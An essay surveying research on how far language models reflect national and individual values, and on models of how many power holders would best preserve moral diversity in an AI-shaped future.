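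A further reply pointed out that bureaucracies are not random samples of the public, so a hundred Google employees might answer quite differently from a hundred random Americans. A government project would draw on security agencies, the administration and several AI companies, so its average view would probably be closer to the public's than Google's would. The writer guessed that such a project would be closer to American opinion than a Communist Party project would be to Chinese opinion, but admitted knowing little about how far China's leaders differ from its people.

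The objection about random samples greatly weakens the statistical argument for nationality. Suppose the variance in answers is 100, with 10 units between countries, 20 between organisations in the same country and 70 between people in the same organisation.

1. If each group of 100 people is a random sample of its country, nearly everything except the national difference averages out, and nationality accounts for 92% of the variance between groups, as in the earlier table.
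2. If each group comes from a single organisation, the 20 units between organisations remain, and individual differences add 0.7 units. Nationality now accounts for 10 units out of 30.7, or 33%.

The 20 units are invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for AI projects. If such projects attract similar people everywhere, for example engineers enthusiastic about technology, American and Chinese projects could differ from each other as much as the two publics do and still both be far from the values of humanity as a whole.

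Other participants thought institutions mattered more than the values of the people inside them. They pointed out that American voters, courts, journalists and non-profits can obstruct a bad decision, and that voters can change the government every four years. One person instead preferred China, arguing that it would share the wealth from AI more equally. Another replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism".

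They also argued about voting systems. One participant blamed first-past-the-post for producing leaders most Americans would not consider reasonable, and preferred methods in which voters rank the candidates. Suppose 35% of voters put A first, 33% put B first and 32% put C first, and the supporters of A and B all rank C second. A wins under first-past-the-post, but C would beat A by 65 to 35 and B by 67 to 33. The same electorate can therefore produce different leaders depending on the voting method. Another participant doubted that this explains much, since the Nazis came to power under proportional representation and the United States achieved its successes under first-past-the-post.

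### Whose opinions language models express

Developers first train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict large amounts of text. They then adjust the models using sample answers and people's choices between alternative answers, a stage called post-training. Both stages give some people's opinions more influence than others'.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They asked each question 20 times, took each model's most frequent answer, and compared it with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries. The alignment score is 1 if a person and a model give the same answer to every question, and falls as their answers move apart.

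Average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 across models. Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians were furthest away. The gap between them (0.09) was larger than the gap between Protestants and Muslims (0.05), between people who felt comfortable on their income and those who found it hardest to cope (0.04), or between women and men (0.01). More educated, richer and less religious people tended to be closer to the models.

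Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Fifteen other characteristics, including religion, education and occupation, together explained about as much or less. Country and these characteristics combined explained 28% to 43%. For most models, country explained much less of the variation when Wightman and colleagues used only questions about Schwartz's personal values. This fits other surveys, in which little of the variation in those values lies between countries.

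A high score does not always mean that a model shares people's opinions. If people are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 10, a model that always answers 5 is 2.7 points away from them on average, while one that always answers 10 is 5 points away. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest average score, often chose the middle of the scale.

A model's opinions may not match those of the country that built it. Liu and colleagues used a similar score to compare models with WVS respondents. When asked in English, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.82 for China. OpenAI's GPT-5 was slightly closer to Chinese opinion, at 0.83. Adding Chinese developers to an alliance would therefore not automatically give it AI systems with Chinese values.

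### People's preferences and models' responses

The studies above use survey questions, but people mostly ask chatbots for practical help. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared 15,000 people with 21 models on 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. The participants came from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

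For each request, participants chose between a standard response from one model and three responses that the researchers selected to express different values. Most of these differences in values followed the two dimensions of Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map, which run from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. The models wrote their own responses to the same requests, and another AI system classified them. This system was right 80–91% of the time on responses that the researchers had already labelled.

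People's preferences varied widely in all five countries. In English, almost all the models' responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. This figure is generous, because it counts everyone who scored at least as high as the models' minimum on both dimensions. However, part of the difference may arise because people chose between deliberately contrasting responses, whereas the models wrote their own.

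A narrow range of responses can make later training narrower too. When people tell a chatbot about a bereavement, some may want it to affirm their faith and others may want secular advice. If developers offer people only secular responses to choose from, the resulting data cannot show that anyone wanted a religious one.

Using several companies' models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from five countries write about 74,000 passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. Each passage had to support a position, oppose it or stay neutral, and they measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. The language of the prompt, mostly in combination with the topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where the neutral passages fell, while differences involving the choice of model accounted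 for 12%. Part of the similarity between models may come from the prompts, since every model received the same translations.

### Asking models to speak for other countries

A government could try to make up for a model's narrow opinions by asking it what people elsewhere would want. How well this works depends on the wording. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to four models (Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), in 13 combinations of language and country. They used four kinds of prompt:

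- the question alone, in the local language
- the question with a statement that the user came from the country
- an instruction to answer as if the model came from the country
- a request to predict how someone from the country would answer

Asking the model to predict the country's answers worked best for three of the four models. GPT-5.4's ordinary English answers were 0.34 away from the target country's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was still 0.34 when the prompt mentioned the user's country, but it fell to 0.31 when the model answered as a local and 0.27 when it predicted the country's answers. The distance cannot reach zero when people in the country disagree, because the model gives only one answer. Claude did about equally well with all three prompts that named a country.

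Predictions improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India, whose opinions differ clearly from those in English-speaking countries, and on subjects such as religion. The models were much worse at predicting trust in institutions and views on democracy. For example, GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and failed to predict the unusually high trust among Chinese people. Models would therefore be least reliable on some of the questions most relevant to who should control AI.

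*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* reports larger errors in nine older open models, which anyone can download. The researchers described people by their country and two other characteristics, such as age and income, and compared the models' answers with real people's answers to 160 WVS questions in 59 countries. Most models simulated people in richer countries more accurately.

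Simulated answers for poorer countries could also skew towards American ones. About 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, but in simulations with the most accurate model, GLM-4-9B, the figure was around 40% for both. On more than half of the questions, the model's simulated Iraqi answers were closer to real Americans' answers than to real Iraqis' answers.

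### Variety lost within and between countries

Training a model on survey answers can make its answers more accurate but less varied. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) asked six small open models to answer 31 WVS questions as 80 individuals from each of 14 countries. The prompts described each person's sex, age, education and other characteristics. The researchers then trained the models on the answers of 20 people per country and tested them again.

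Training raised every model's agreement with the real respondents. But it also reduced the average difference between the simulated answers of people from different countries, from between 18 and 31 to below 11 on a scale from 0 to 100. Among real people, the difference was 38. Real respondents used an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7. For example, 54% of real respondents said they trusted people of another nationality "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time.

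These figures can't be used to tell how much of the lost difference is national and how much is individual, because two people from different countries also differ as individuals. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured variety within countries separately, by comparing the standard deviations of simulated and real answers to six WVS questions in 12 countries. A figure of 100% means the simulated and real answers are equally spread out.

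| Stage of training | Western countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| After initial training on text | 121% | 122% |
| After training on sample answers | 81% | 43% |
| After further training, including on WVS answers | 76% | 33% |

The models in the table are all versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The last one retained only 11% of the real spread in Nigeria. It produced the answer "never" for all 1,544 respondents on whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, although the average Kenyan answer was 3.4 on a ten-point scale. This is a mistake in a simulated survey, but many people would prefer a powerful AI system to give that answer.

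A model that makes the best guess about each individual will always lose some variety. If 70% of the people who fit a description would say yes, the best guess for each of them is yes, so the guesses leave out the answers of the other 30%. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser with the same descriptions would keep about 31% of the real spread. The figures for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were below that.

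When AI models simulate survey answers, differences between countries can shrink even more than differences within them. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used two small open models to simulate people from 30 countries answering 42 questions from the European Social Survey. In the main tests, the standard deviation of answers within a country was about 60% of the real figure. With the same detailed descriptions of respondents, the standard deviation of country averages was only 28% of the real figure. If differences between countries made up 10% of the real variance, they would make up about 2% of the variance in the simulated answers.

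When Wang ran the same simulation again, about 95% of the remaining variety within countries proved to be random variation between runs. The simulated answers barely correlated with those of the particular people described. Adding a country's name to basic facts about age and sex raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from about zero to 0.52, but adding more personal details did not consistently improve it. A simple average of neighbouring countries' survey results estimated a country's opinions more accurately than the models did.

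### What restores the variety

Making a model's output more random restores almost none of the lost variety in its answers. When Ziaei raised the randomness setting from its minimum to the model's normal level, the spread of simulated answers increased only from 50% to 51% of the spread of real answers.

Ziaei also tried rewarding a smaller model for each answer in proportion to the share of people in the country who gave it. If 60% of people say yes, then yes earns a reward of 0.6 and no earns 0.4, so the model earns the most by always saying yes. This turns a 60–40 split into complete agreement, as the uniform districts did in the voting example. With this training, the spread fell to 21%.

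Prompting a model in a country's local language often brings its answers closer to national opinion. Liu and colleagues found that this happened in more than 82% of 240 comparisons covering ten countries. *Representational Equality* gives an extreme case. When people had to choose between freedom and security, 70% of Americans chose freedom and 90% of Jordanians chose security. When told to answer as a Jordanian, Qwen2.5-72B always chose freedom in English but gave security a probability of 79% in Arabic.

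Giving a model real survey results can also help. *Representational Equality* found that adding the same group's answers to three related questions made most of the models more accurate and reduced the differences in accuracy between countries. Training on people's preferences between responses brought no consistent improvement.

A more elaborate approach starts with the values of real people. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) turned survey respondents' answers into short descriptions of their values, then asked models to answer other questions as each respondent. This made estimates of national averages more accurate, especially for countries such as Ghana, but the models' answers still varied too little.

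To correct this, Abels and colleagues spread out the probabilities that a model gives to each answer while keeping the average the same. If the model gives answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 a probability of *p*, the new probability *q* of each answer *r* is proportional to

*p*^(1/*T*) × e^(*βr*)

A value of *T* above 1 makes the unlikely answers more likely. This would normally shift the average too, so *β* moves it back. Suppose the original probabilities are 10%, 85%, 4% and 1%, with an average answer of 1.96. Setting *T* to 2 gives 21%, 60%, 13% and 7%, and raises the average to 2.05. Correcting with *β* then gives about 24%, 60%, 11% and 5%, which restores the original average but triples the original variance. With this adjustment, the simulated answers were about as varied as real ones. However, the method does not identify which individuals hold the rarer views.

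For everyday requests, Zhang, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method, asking a model to write four responses at once that reflected diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one emphasising survival values rose from 30% to 53%. The researchers then used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries. They published these as the Community Alignment dataset, which developers can use to train models on a wider range of preferences.

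Some of the missing variety can therefore be recovered, but only if someone collects people's opinions and chooses to use them. A government that wanted to know what Jordanians thought could ask its AI system in Arabic and supply recent survey data, but it could also leave the system as it was if it did not care.

### From survey answers to the use of power

These studies do not show what an AI system would do with power. A model could predict perfectly how Nigerians would vote on a budget and still divide the money as officials in Washington instructed. Another might give a single opinion on each survey question but faithfully carry out the decisions of a very diverse parliament.

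A single answer is also poor evidence of a model's own position. In the neutral texts that Amayuelas and colleagues collected, 88% of the variation was between texts with the same model, language and topic, and most of that came from the wording of the request. The main comparison in the European study by Wightman and colleagues left out eight questions, mostly about controversial topics or particular institutions, because some models refused to answer them. These may be the questions on which models and people differ most.

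A shared bias could still affect decisions if many officials relied on similar models. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the passages supporting a position with those opposing it, and an AI judge rated 14.5% of the pairs as uneven. The imbalance was greatest on gender, immigration and climate change, and it favoured the same side in all 11 models. If legislators from opposing parties used these models to draft their arguments, one side could regularly get better help, even though the legislators disagreed as much as before.

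## What diversity among power holders is worth

Even if a government's AI systems reflected every outlook among its citizens, the rest of humanity might have good reason to object to its rule. The strength of the objection depends on why moral diversity matters. One large country may be varied enough if the aim is to make sure somebody with good values has influence. But if everyone has a right to a say, Nigerians would still need a vote of their own, however varied Americans' values are.

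In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes two benefits of diversity that Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen propose in a draft paper. When people care intensely about different things, a society can cure cancer, help the homeless and protest against unjust government at once. And when some people explore unusual moral views, most will be mistaken, but a few may make advances, as early opponents of slavery did. Dissenters can provide both benefits without holding power. The arguments about AI are narrower because they concern how many different people should hold power.

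### Eight orders of magnitude, then one

In a Forethought note on world government, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar count the people with power on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase is worth the same. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million people takes eight tenfold increases, and moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. They conclude that replacing an autocracy with a coalition of democracies does far more for moral diversity than extending the coalition to all countries.

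The count is about right for the eight likely allies, since humanity is 11 times their combined population of 760 million. But it is not obvious why we should count factors of ten instead of people. Extending control from the allies to everyone would add 7.4 billion people, about ten times the allies' population.

Measuring diversity by variance gives yet another result. On average, N people chosen at random from the whole world hold 1 − 1/N of humanity's variance on a question. Two people hold half of it, ten hold 90% and a hundred hold 99%. If 10% of the variance lies between countries, a typical country also holds 90%, so by this measure ten people chosen at random from the world are on average as varied as a typical country of 300 million.

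But those ten strangers would lack almost all of the nation's rare views, which are what the logarithmic count is about. MacAskill and Hadshar value diversity partly because it ensures that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful and morally reflective. This reason depends on whether such people are present, so a larger group helps only if the smaller one might have had none.

### Rare altruists and their rivals

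Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, which the organisation posted under its own name in April 2026, asks how many power holders would be best for the long-term future. It defines the correct values as those the writer would endorse after reflection, and assumes that using twice the resources well is worth twice as much. The main model, which the post credits to MacAskill, has three types of power holder:

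- *Bodhisattvas* (a Buddhist term for people devoted to helping others) want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings.
- *Rivals* want the same space for something incompatible, such as untouched nature or copies of themselves.
- *Easygoers* want a good life in our own galaxy and care little about the rest.

In the model, the power holders auction off the resources of space. Easygoers bid up prices in and near the Milky Way, but distant galaxies stay cheap, and bodhisattvas and rivals divide them. If everyone has equal wealth, the fraction of the possible value achieved is the number of bodhisattvas divided by the combined number of bodhisattvas and rivals. A single bodhisattva among thousands of easygoers could therefore achieve almost all of the possible value.

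Suppose each of N power holders is a bodhisattva with probability p and a rival with probability q. The expected value is

V = p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N)

1. The term (1 − p − q)^N is the chance that the group contains neither type. Nobody then uses the distant galaxies, and the value is zero.
2. If the group contains at least one person of either type, the bodhisattvas' expected share is p/(p + q).

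With p and q both at 1 in 10,000, a group of 10,000 gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.135), or 0.43, and the ceiling is 0.5. Once a group is large enough to reach that ceiling, adding people makes the outcome more predictable but no better on average.

If we knew these rates, the benefit of adding people would rise almost in proportion to the size of the group and then stop rising. It is logarithmic because we are uncertain about the rates. Forethought guesses that 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10–50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1–100% of those have the right starting intuitions. The share of people who meet all three conditions could therefore be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 4.

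The last column of the table shows the effect of such uncertainty. It averages the results for six equally likely rates, from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million, with rivals always as common as bodhisattvas.

| Power holders | Value if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Average value if the rate is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
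| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 100 million | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the rates are uncertain, each tenfold increase in the number of people, up to 100,000, adds about 0.08. This justifies counting orders of magnitude, but only up to about a million people, because beyond that even the rarest bodhisattvas on the list are probably present. The eight allies have far more people than that, so in this model extending control to all of humanity adds nothing. This supports MacAskill and Hadshar's conclusion more strongly than their own count does, if bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common everywhere.

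Adding people helps less if rivals are much more common than bodhisattvas. With one rival per 100 people and one bodhisattva per 10,000, the ceiling is only 0.01, and a few hundred people are enough to get close to it.

### Why the result depends on trade

In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list intense concentration of power among the main threats to a good future. In their longer essay, they explain that a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral views. A reader, OscarD, pointed out that a small random group is also more likely to have an unusually *high* fraction of such people. On average, the fraction is no lower than in a large group.

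For example, suppose one person in 10,000 has good values and everyone spends their resources on their own goals. A random ruler has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using everything well, while eight billion people will almost certainly use about 1 in 10,000 of their resources well, so the expected value is the same. Having more people in power helps only if the first few good people achieve more than later ones do, which trade with easygoers makes possible. MacAskill agreed that this was the argument.

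Political institutions can prevent such trades. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* warns that under majority rule, a majority could ban something a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about it. If an electorate decided by majority vote how to use every galaxy, one bodhisattva per 10,000 voters would achieve nothing, however large the electorate. The model fits owners who each control some resources much better than it fits citizens who elect a government. An alliance could therefore include millions of people with valuable minority views and still lose most of the benefit of that diversity.

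John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, proposes aligning AGI with a process that responds to every person's values, including how strongly they hold them, so that a 51% majority could not decide everything. Unusual values would then have some place in the future. But whoever controls the AI would have to accept this process, and a government that could pursue its own citizens' goals instead may see little reason to. John's proposal also gives everyone a say, so it does not support limiting the process to one country.

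Some pairs of outlooks also allow better trades than others. The Forethought essay gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care most about worship but have different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob seem more alike, but each could probably make a better deal with Claudia than with the other, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to two rival gods. Surveys can measure how far apart two populations' answers are, but not whether both populations could get most of what they want.

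### Goods that many people value a little

Trade may also help when nearly everyone wants distant galaxies for incompatible purposes. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, considers goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Most people might value these goods too little to pay for them single-handedly but enough to pay if everyone else did.

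Suppose a unit of spending on your own project is worth 1 to you, and a unit of spending on the shared good is worth m, much less than 1. If you act alone, you choose your own project. If N people, including you, each agree to give one unit to the shared good, you lose 1 and gain N × m, so the agreement benefits everyone when N is greater than 1/m. With a million people and an m of one thousandth, each person gets back a thousand times what they gave up.

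The post on moral diversity guesses that m is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten between 1 and one in a million. The benefits would then again grow with the logarithm of the number of people, up to about a million. But MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor think it somewhat plausible that people will value their own projects a few billion times as much as shared goods. If the ratio were two billion, 760 million allies would be too few for a deal, but 8.2 billion people would be enough.

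National loyalty is another reason to think that including everyone could matter. Someone who values national benefits 100 times as much as universal ones would rather make a deal with 1 billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. When loyalty is weaker, for example if Americans value national goods ten times as much as universal ones, the preferred deal can depend on who is available to trade with.

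- If all 343 million Americans fund national goods, each of them values the result as much as 3.4 billion units of universal goods.
- If all 760 million people in the eight-country alliance fund universal goods, the result is 760 million units.
- If all of humanity does so, the result is 8.2 billion units.

Americans would prefer the national deal to the alliance's, but they would prefer the worldwide deal to both.

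All of these deals tempt people to let others pay. A contract that needs everyone's signature fails if one person refuses, and a contract that needs 90% encourages people to hope to be among the 10% who don't sign. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor therefore favour spreading power widely under a government that can tax. In their example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion. They spend $99 trillion on the shared good if they coordinate and nothing if they don't. A single ruler with all the money also spends nothing on it.

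These results depend on people's preferences. People today rarely give more when they learn that a charity achieves more per dollar, and if that continues, making shared goods effectively cheaper will change little. With some other preferences, a single ruler whose private wants are easily satisfied would fund more shared goods than a large group would. Shared goods, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers, can also be worthless or harmful.

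The three writers also describe how even a dictator might fund shared goods. Some decision theorists think you should treat your own choice as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose. A dictator who believed this might expect distant civilisations to match any spending on goods they all value. The number of power holders on Earth would then matter much less, but counting on a dictator to accept the theory would be risky.

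### People who disagree with the ruler

A dictator may have no one nearby who dares to disagree. Forethought thinks that rulers will reflect better on their values if they have equals who challenge them, and that most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of power holders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred. Drawing them from different ideological groups would also help. But they would have to spend time with each other rather than only with friends and AI systems that flatter them.

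Rare outlooks may also need powerful supporters who can use AI to develop them and persuade others. The post suggests that some power holders, perhaps between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, would ask their AI systems to make the best case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. If so, about 10,000 power holders would be enough to include at least one such person.

On many questions, a hundred random Americans would disagree with one another almost as much as a hundred random humans. But the American group would include only about one Muslim, compared with about 26 in the global group. If Islam contains a moral insight that other traditions lack, the American group would be much less likely to hear a good case for it.

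Diversity would matter less if reflection led everyone to the same values. MacAskill says many people have told him that, for this reason, even a world under a single ruler would have a good chance of a near-best future. He and Moorhouse doubt it. One reason people agree today that health and wealth are good is that both are useful for almost any goal. This agreement could disappear once technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals directly. A ruler might also refuse to reflect on anything that threatened their identity or interests.

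### Rare destroyers

Including more people also makes it more likely that one of them is dangerous. Forethought adds *destroyers* to the model of bodhisattvas and rivals and assumes that a single destroyer reduces all value to zero, for example by setting off a catastrophe that spreads through space. If each power holder is a destroyer with probability d, the expected value becomes

V = p/(p + q) × ((1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N)

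The expression in the outer brackets is the chance that the group contains no destroyer and at least one bodhisattva or rival. If d is 1 in a million, and p and q are still 1 in 10,000, the value is 0.43 with 10,000 power holders, 0.18 with a million and practically zero with ten million. The value peaks at about 26,000 power holders. Forethought guesses that d is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, and finds that adding people stops helping at about 10,000.

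Taken literally, this model rules out every large democracy. Even if only 1 person in 100 million were a destroyer, the United States would have three or four and the eight allies seven or eight, so the model gives no reason to prefer the allies to humanity. But a vote does not give an ordinary person the power to destroy a galaxy. The danger comes from individuals who can act alone, and good institutions might stop them. Forethought thinks it unlikely that one person could do so much damage, and gives this model less weight than the others.

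Threats are a related problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. *Convergence and Compromise* warns that carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value, especially if bad outcomes count for more than good ones.

### Ten thousand insiders

Taking the models together, Forethought estimates that the best number of power holders is between 10,000 and 1 million. The post lists several reasons for caution:

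- It leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimacy of coups, and the tendency of power grabs to select bad people.
- The results depend heavily on guesses, above all about how rare people with the correct values are.
- The correct values might not treat twice the resources as twice as good, which would probably strengthen the case for diversity.

The writer's best guess is that the ideal amount of diversity is higher than the models suggest. The post's main practical conclusion is that preventing coups by small groups is especially important compared with preventing more diffuse concentrations of power, such as rising wealth inequality.

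The estimate assumes that power holders differ as much as randomly chosen humans do, in which case Iceland's population of roughly 390,000 would be about the ideal size. Surveys suggest that the citizens of one country come fairly close to this on many questions, though less so on religion and sexuality. The members of a close-knit elite differ much less. The president's hand-picked advisers in the previous section's example had 8% of their country's variance. If 10% of humanity's variance lies between countries, that is about 7% of humanity's, compared with an average of 50% for two random strangers. Adding more advisers with similar views would hardly change this.

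Selection can also change how common the rare types are. If 10,000 insiders come from an organisation where bodhisattvas and rivals are both ten times rarer than in the world, the value falls from 0.43 to 0.09. If instead bodhisattvas are ten times more common there than in the world and rivals are no more common, it rises to 0.91. People who seize power in a coup seem unlikely to be such an altruistic group.

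In a whole country, N is so large that only the rates p and q matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that bodhisattvas are a fifth as common in one country as in the world, while rivals are as common there as in the world. The value falls from 0.5 to 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, and adding more citizens in the same proportions cannot raise it. A gap this large is possible, since the earlier bell-curve model produced a sixfold gap for a rare view. But if bodhisattvas and rivals were both a fifth as common, the value would still be 0.5. Forethought thinks the two types have much in common, including an unusual interest in distant galaxies.

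Including more countries is safer because nobody knows which ones have the better ratio. Suppose the world consists of the country in the illustration and another of equal size, where bodhisattvas are 1.8 times as common as in the world overall. The second country alone would achieve 0.64. Choosing one of the two at random gives 0.40 on average, while including both gives 0.50. On the logarithmic scale, this doubling of the population is a gain of just 0.3 orders of magnitude. That scale misses the benefit because it assumes the added people have the same mix of values as those already included.

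### More countries as protection against autocracy

Adding countries could also make it harder for one leader to take over. In a footnote to the world government note, Forethought supposes a 20% chance that a democracy's leader has authoritarian impulses. If n leaders would all have to cooperate to turn the project into an autocracy, the chance is 0.2^n, or 0.16% with four countries.

This assumes that the countries' risks are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a political wave that gives every ally an 80% chance of an authoritarian leader, and that without the wave each ally's chance is about 13%. Each ally's overall risk is still 20%, but the chance that all four have authoritarian leaders at once is 4%, about 26 times as high as if the risks were independent.

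One reader of the note argued that we might expect such waves because people often agree more with foreigners who share their ideology than with political opponents at home. National elections could then become contests between the same international factions. Having most variation within countries would then be a source of risk, because the same movement could find supporters in every member state. Countries with different political histories might offer more protection than close allies do.

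### The dispute over virtual representation

The idea that some people can stand in for others who share their outlook is much older than AI. In the 1760s, supporters of Parliament's right to tax the American colonies argued that Parliament represented the colonists "virtually". Most people in Britain could not vote either, and Manchester had no MP of its own, but they claimed that Parliament looked after them all.

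The colonists replied that a tax on people in Manchester who could not vote usually fell on voters too, so members of Parliament had a reason to keep it low. But a tax on Americans could spare British voters from paying more themselves.

In *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland* (1792), Edmund Burke accepted that people could have good representatives they had not elected, provided the representatives shared their interests and feelings. But he thought this would not last without some actual electoral connection. VoegelinView's *The True Sense of the People* points out that Burke, though famous for this idea of virtual representation, did not think it worked for American colonists or Irish Catholics. According to *The Avatars of virtual representation* (Parvu 2010), modern versions drop Burke's belief in fixed national interests and a natural aristocracy, but their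 representatives are still not elected by the people they represent.

The argument that one country contains humanity's values has the same structure, and it faces the colonists' objection. A farmer in Iowa and a farmer in Bangladesh may both believe that governments should protect people from floods, but they live beside different rivers. If only the Iowan can vote, the government will probably spend its money on the Mississippi.

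The same problem arises with the wealth that AI might create. The universalism experiment found an average split of 62.5 to 37.5 in favour of compatriots. If Americans applied that ratio to each compatriot and each foreigner, the United States would keep about 7% of the wealth, not far above its 4% share of humanity. If they applied it to their country and the rest of the world as a whole, the United States would keep 62.5%, nearly 40 times as much per person as everyone else. The experiment does not show which they would do.

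Excluding someone can also be unfair even when it doesn't change the result. Suppose two sisters agree about everything, and an election official turns one of them away because the other will vote the same way. The official has wronged her, even though the outcome may be the same. On this view, a Nigerian who agrees with millions of Americans still has a claim to her own say.

MacAskill and Hadshar doubt that the United States would give up enough power for global democracy, and fear that demanding it could lead the country to proceed alone. They also worry that a world electorate would be more open to authoritarian rule, although the survey behind this concern asked only about people's own countries. Their proposal would give countries outside the coalition major benefits and credible assurances that the coalition would respect their sovereignty. These are good reasons to accept an imperfect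 arrangement if the alternative is worse, but they don't remove the excluded people's claim to a say. Without a vote, those people would also have little power to enforce the coalition's promises.

Their other reply is that most beings who matter morally are future people, animals or digital minds, whom neither a coalition nor a global democracy would represent. But a hundred million people and 8 billion people are both tiny numbers compared with all future beings. If this makes it unimportant to extend control to 8 billion people, it also makes it unimportant to extend control from one ruler to a hundred million. The case for a coalition over an autocracy therefore needs another argument, such as moral diversity or protection against tyranny.

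### Opinions about the distant future

Forethought's models are about what people would do with distant galaxies after long reflection. The surveys asked about divorce, God and incomes, and respondents often spent a few seconds on each question. Two people who agree on all of these could still want very different things for the far future. Even two people who think only pleasure matters might disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of minds should have them.

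MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a long walk. Two people who leave the same place in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. The effect of reflection on differences between countries depends on how people's views change. Suppose the total variance in views today is 1, and 10% of it lies between countries.

- If reflection makes every existing difference ten times as large, the between-country share stays at 10%.
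- If each person's views drift independently and add 9 units of variance within countries, the share falls to 1%.
- If compatriots also drift together, perhaps because they rely on the same national AI system, and this adds another 9 units between countries, the share rises to 48%.

A defender of the survey evidence can reply that people's current values are the best available guide to where their reflection will start. This is reasonable if the most important decisions come soon, before people's views change much. If the decisions come after centuries of AI-assisted reflection, how people reflect and whose AI systems advise them could matter more than which country they came from.
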